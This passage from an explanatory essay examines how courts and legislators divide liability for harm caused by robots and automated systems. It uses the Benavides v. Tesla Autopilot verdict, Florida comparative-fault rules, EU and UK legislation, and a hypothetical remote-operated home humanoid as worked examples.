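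The supervisor needs checking as well. If he approves every restart, nobody can tell from his record whether he inspects the bench or just signs the form. So once a month the safety engineer leaves a harmless fault, such as a loose gate latch, for him to find.

The plant manager must provide enough trained staff for workers to change places every half-hour and, when the safety engineer is away, appoint a deputy with the same powers. Time lost to a stop does not count against anyone's production target. Nobody may change the arm's speed, force, software or panel length until the safety engineer has repeated the tests. The integrator's engineer and the safety engineer sign the specification to confirm that they understand how the arm behaves and will answer for its settings, which satisfies the tracing condition.

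Suppose someone climbs over the gate and the panel hits him anyway. The records show that a software update the night before delayed the tone by 0.6 seconds, and that the worker pressed the button 1.2 seconds after hearing it. The worker was within his limit, but the total response took 2.05 seconds and the corner of the panel needed only 2 to reach the person. The investigator would ask who had allowed the arm to run without repeating the tests. If the tone had sounded on time and the worker had taken 4 seconds, the investigator would start with the worker, and would also check whether anyone had relieved him that morning.

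## How courts and legislators divide liability for robot harm

A specification like the one for the panel bench helps an investigator establish who failed to do what. If the case goes to court, a judge or jury must also decide who pays and how much. The woman whose wrist the panel broke could bring two main kinds of claim.

### Negligence, defective products and shared fault

A negligence claim is about conduct, such as the factory's decision to run a walkway past the bench.

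A strict product liability claim is about the product. She would not have to show that the arm's manufacturer was careless, only that the arm was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In Re* (2020), a decision approving standard instructions for juries, describes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect makes a product different from its intended design and less safe as a result. An example would be a single arm with a badly wired force sensor.
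- A design defect affects every unit. Jurors may ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use, or whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits. An example would be a model of arm that always pushes back hard enough to break a wrist.
- A failure to warn is a defect if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence made the product unreasonably dangerous. An example would be a manual that does not mention that the arm pushes back.

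Florida jurors judge a design by what engineers knew when the company made the product, not when the accident happened. The rules also protect foreseeable bystanders, so it would not matter that the woman had never bought or used a robot arm.

When several parties are at fault, a court can assign each a percentage of the blame, which lawyers call comparative fault. In Florida, each party pays only its own percentage of the damages, according to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 768.81*. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can instead collect the full amount from any one liable party, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them.

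Suppose the woman's losses are $200,000, and a court assigns half the fault to the factory and half to an integrator that has gone bankrupt. She would receive $100,000 under Florida's rule and $200,000 under joint and several liability.

### The Key Largo crash

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury applied these rules to a car that a driver and an automated system were controlling together. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts.

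On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which controlled the steering and speed and limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h) on this kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h) while Autopilot kept steering.

McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

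McGee had enough time to stop. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, a distance the car covered in 11 seconds. Under hard braking of 7 m/s², the car would have stopped in about 55 metres, so he had about 9 seconds to start braking. By his own account, nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot disengaged 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed an alert, which a driver reaching for the floor was unlikely to see. By then the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe, so even immediate hard braking could not have stopped it in time.

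The two sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver presses the accelerator up to 20% of the way, and that McGee had pressed it no further. They disagreed about whether automatic speed control and emergency braking were still available while he pressed it. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

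Drivers can override a car's automation to different degrees. In Key Largo, McGee set the speed and Autopilot steered, so neither had sole control of the car. In a later fatal crash in Texas, the driver pressed the pedal all the way down and overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Tesla also had records of McGee misusing Autopilot. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspend Autopilot when a driver is inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had not significantly restricted his access.

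### What the jury had to decide

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled on which claims could go to trial. She dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim because the plaintiffs had not shown that McGee's Autopilot differed from Tesla's design. They had argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but she did not accept that the technology's complexity excused them from producing evidence.

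Her ruling matters for robots that share software. If all 10,000 copies of a program have the same fault, a claimant will usually have to prove a design defect, which means arguing about what consumers expected or whether a safer design was available.

The plaintiffs' experts alleged three main design defects: Autopilot worked on roads where Tesla's manual said its steering was not intended to be used, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and failed to respond to obstacles it had detected. By 2019, Cadillac's Super Cruise prevented drivers from using it on unsuitable roads. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no 2019 car had all the features the experts wanted, and that tests of the most advanced models showed none could have avoided the crash at that speed.

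Tesla's tests are a good answer to the complaint about braking. They are less relevant to the other two complaints, because restricting Autopilot or monitoring McGee better could have helped by making him watch the road, even if no car could have stopped by itself. Those two complaints are weak on causation, since the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and drivers without it had also run that stop sign. Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs needed evidence that the design was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the crash, and did not have to exclude the possibility that McGee would have reached for his phone anyway.

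The failure-to-warn claim also went to the jury. Bloom regarded the messages on the car's display as instructions rather than warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death. The manual did contain warnings about injury and death, but McGee had not read it. His failure to read it would normally defeat the claim, since better wording cannot help someone who doesn't read the warning. But the manual was electronic, and an expert said that drivers had difficulty getting to the warnings, so the jury had to consider whether Tesla was partly to blame for McGee not reading them.

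McGee's evidence supported both sides. He knew he was responsible for driving safely, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. He knew enough to be blamed, though he may have misjudged how much Autopilot would help him.

### How $129 million in losses became a $243 million verdict

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The table uses the figures in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*.

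| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| McGee's 67%, which Tesla does not have to pay | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total Tesla has to pay | $242.6 million |

McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*). Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

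Punitive damages make up more than four fifths of the total. They are meant to punish and deter, so the jury did not reduce them by McGee's share. To award them, jurors had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Bloom let the question go to trial partly because US safety investigators had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not done so.

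In its motion, Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said he was speeding in the dark, looking for his phone, and pressing the accelerator while ignoring or overriding the car's safety features. Tesla asked Bloom to set aside the verdict, order a new trial or at least reduce the damages.

One of Tesla's fallback arguments was that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the cap is based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, it is about $128 million, and the jury's punitive award is too high. If it is based on the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million, and the award is allowed. The division of fault could therefore affect punitive damages as well as compensation.

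Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She said that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

In July, business groups supported the appeal in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one can make them liable for leaving out others. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

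The business groups' argument is strongest for a feature that only adds protection, such as a second airbag. It is weaker for Autopilot because the plaintiffs argued that the system made drivers less attentive. A company that adds a feature with that effect has a reason to add a safeguard against it.

In September, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the amounts and the finding of liability could still change.

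### What the percentages measure

The verdict's percentages, 67% for McGee and 33% for Tesla, are shares of fault, not measures of how much each party contributed to causing the harm. Florida's old standard instructions encouraged the causal reading because jurors had to decide what percentage of the total fault each party had "caused". In 2020 the Supreme Court of Florida approved new wording, under which jurors decide what percentage they "apportion" to each party. The committee that drafted the change had found the old wording confusing, since it is unclear how anyone can cause fault.

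According to UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, Canadian courts divide liability by how far each party departed from the standard of care, not by how much each party's act contributed to the harm.

Dividing liability by causal influence would give different numbers. If the crash needed both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design, each scores 1 on Halpern and Chockler's measure. If the crash would have happened even with a better design, Tesla's design was probably not a cause, and Tesla should not have been liable.

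The 33% figure also does not mean that the jurors were 33% sure that the design mattered. The plaintiffs had to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, so jurors who were only 33% sure should have found for Tesla.

The figures are best understood as a judgment about how to share the cost of the harm. The jurors had no formula, and they were comparing McGee's careless driving with a strict liability claim that does not require Tesla to have been careless. The committee that drafted Florida's jury instructions suggests in its notes that "responsibility" may be the best word in strict liability cases. Another reasonable jury might have chosen 50%, which would have raised Tesla's share of the compensation to $64.5 million.

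These percentages have large consequences that depend on who was hurt. In a 2011 note included in the Florida Senate's text of the statute, legislators declared that courts should apportion fault among everyone responsible in product cases. McGee's carelessness therefore reduced what the bystanders could collect from Tesla.

If McGee had been the injured person suing Tesla, he could have recovered nothing under the same percentages. Florida now bars people from recovering damages if they are more than 50% at fault for their own harm, according to FindLaw's *Florida Statutes Title XLV. Torts § 768.81. Comparative fault*. A manufacturer that a jury finds 33% responsible can therefore owe millions or nothing, depending on whether the injured person was mostly at fault.

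### The European Union's rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers compensation after an injury, while the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) and the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) set duties that apply beforehand. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, including the duty to make human oversight possible.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires of the manufacturer | What it requires of the deployer | Response time |
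|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for countries to put it into national law | Compensate people whom a defective product injures | Nothing simply for using the product | None |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Assess risks and design safe controls, stops and wireless links | Little directly, since separate workplace laws cover employers | No number of seconds |
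| AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Make effective human oversight possible, including a way to halt the system safely | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | None |

The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The requirement to avoid additional risks matters for a humanoid that might fall when it stops. The regulation also requires manufacturers to make sure a lost wireless connection does not create a hazard. But it sets no time limit in seconds for a stop, so engineers have to work one out using a risk assessment and technical standards.

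The AI Act nearly meets the criteria for a fair role, since it requires overseers to have training, authority and support. But a company could give a trained worker a stop button and full authority to use it, with too little time to press it. It would then be debatable whether oversight was "effective". The political agreement of May 2026 also planned to put AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying the AI Act directly, so robot manufacturers may have to meet their oversight duties through that regulation.

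Legislators can set numerical limits in rules. For example, United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, normally gives a driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop itself.

The Product Liability Directive changes more for injured people. It treats software as a product and requires courts to take account of a product's ability to learn after it is sold. Manufacturers remain liable for defects later caused by updates under their control, or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety. The directive addresses part of Matthias's worry that learning machines leave nobody responsible, because the claimant need not show that the manufacturer could have predicted a particular movement. But countries may let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

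The directive also divides liability differently from Florida law. A manufacturer cannot pay an injured person less because a third party contributed to the harm, but it can try to recover money from that party afterwards. If a European court found Tesla's car defective on the Key Largo facts and valued the losses at the same $129 million, the bystanders could claim all of it from Tesla rather than 33%, and Tesla would have to seek McGee's share from him.

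The directive does not provide for punitive damages, so Tesla would still pay less than in Florida. European courts also usually award much less for grief and pain.

Negligence remains a matter for each country. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI in 2025.

### A protected role in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, if the authorities have approved a car to drive itself with someone ready to take over, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. A user-in-charge cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They are still responsible for other matters, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

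When the car needs the person to drive, it must issue a "transition demand" and keep driving safely for a set period. The protection lasts until that period ends, when the person takes on a driver's responsibilities even if they have not taken the wheel. The Act does not set the period in seconds but requires it to be long enough for the person to prepare to take control. The car must also deal safely with someone who does not respond.

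This is close to the rule that short windows suggest, since it does not hold people responsible for driving until they have had time to take over. But any fixed period will be too short for some people. On the hypothetical curve of takeover times used earlier, about 2 drivers in 1,000 would need more than 10 seconds, so a 10-second period would end their protection before they were ready. Prosecutors and courts could take that into account.

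The Act would not have protected McGee, because it protects people using a system that allows them to stop watching the road. Autopilot required him to watch the road throughout, so it was not self-driving under the Act, and he was also controlling the speed with his foot.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays compensation when an insured self-driving car causes an accident, and can then claim from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to prove a software defect to be compensated. The government aims to have the full 2024 scheme running in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet had to decide the limits of this protection.

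### A home humanoid with a remote driver

None of these laws was written for a case like this invented one. A humanoid robot does simple jobs in a flat by itself and calls a remote worker for difficult ones. As it carries a pan of hot soup from the cooker to the table, the worker, in another city, moves its arms using a headset and hand controllers, while the robot's own software controls its legs and balance. This is shared control. A visitor walks into the kitchen, the worker pulls the pan back too late, and the soup scalds the visitor's arm.

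The visitor was 1.5 seconds from the pan when she came into view. The worker needed 0.7 seconds to notice and react, the robot needed 0.5 seconds to stop the pan, and video and commands usually take a total of 0.2 seconds to travel over the network. That makes 1.4 seconds, just short enough to prevent the injury. If the network delay that day was 0.6 seconds, the total was 1.8 seconds, and even an attentive worker would have been too late.

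Liability depends on facts that the visitor could not have seen from the kitchen.

| If the evidence shows that | Liability moves towards | Because |
|---|---|---|
| The delay was 0.2 seconds and the worker was reading a message | The remote-driving company | An employer usually answers for a worker's negligence |
| The company had told the worker to drive four robots at once | The remote-driving company, for its own conduct | It made the job unachievable |
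| The delay was 0.6 seconds and the robot accepted remote commands at any delay | The maker | A safer design would have put the pan down when the delay exceeded 0.25 seconds |
| A software update removed a working 0.25-second limit | The software supplier, and the maker if it approved the update | The update made the product defective |
| A loose connector in this robot alone slowed its arm | The maker, and perhaps the part's supplier | This is a manufacturing defect |
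| The robot had sounded a "keep out" alarm and the owner waved the visitor in | The owner | The owner ignored a clear warning |

Several of these can be true at once. Suppose the visitor's losses are €100,000. The robot had no delay limit, the remote-driving company kept operating it over a connection it knew was poor, and the owner ignored the alarm. A court assigns 50% of the liability to the maker, 30% to the remote-driving company and 20% to the owner, but the remote-driving company is bankrupt and uninsured.

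Under Florida's rule, the visitor would collect €70,000. Under the EU directive, she could claim the full €100,000 from the maker because its product was defective, and the maker would have to pursue the others for their shares. The directive places the risk of a bankrupt partner on the maker, which, unlike the visitor, could have checked the company's insurance before working with it.

A harder legal question is whether the remote driving is part of the product. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker controls how it is integrated. If a maker sells "help with difficult jobs" as a feature of its robot, the software and network for remote driving may meet that test. But if everything worked as designed and the worker was clumsy, the visitor would probably have to prove negligence. A maker that employs the worker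 is likely to pay whether the cause was a defect or the worker's negligence. If the maker uses a contractor with few assets, the visitor may win her case and still go unpaid, so lawmakers could reasonably require such contractors to carry insurance.

The EU's oversight duties may not help much in a private flat. Under the AI Act, people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so the owner would have no duty to train anyone. The remote-driving company could have that duty if the robot is a high-risk system. The Machinery Regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU laws cover, and the parties might first have to argue about whether a humanoid counts as one of these appliances.

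The UK's protection for users-in-charge covers only road vehicles, so it would not apply to the remote worker. A similar rule could protect such workers from blame for harm that occurs before they have had a set time to respond, measured from when the picture reaches their headset.

To use any of these rules, the visitor needs to know which movements came from the worker and which from the robot's software, how long each command took to arrive, and which software version was running. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* accused Tesla of withholding or destroying data from the car. Tesla says in its motion that the court found no bad faith.

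Under the EU directive, a visitor with a plausible case can ask a court to make the defendants disclose relevant evidence. If a defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. This rule helps the visitor less if the maker never recorded the delays, because the maker would have nothing to disclose. The court could still presume a defect if the technology made proof excessively difficult and the visitor showed that a defect was likely. A maker therefore can't count on winning just because it kept no log, but a log would make the visitor's case much stronger.
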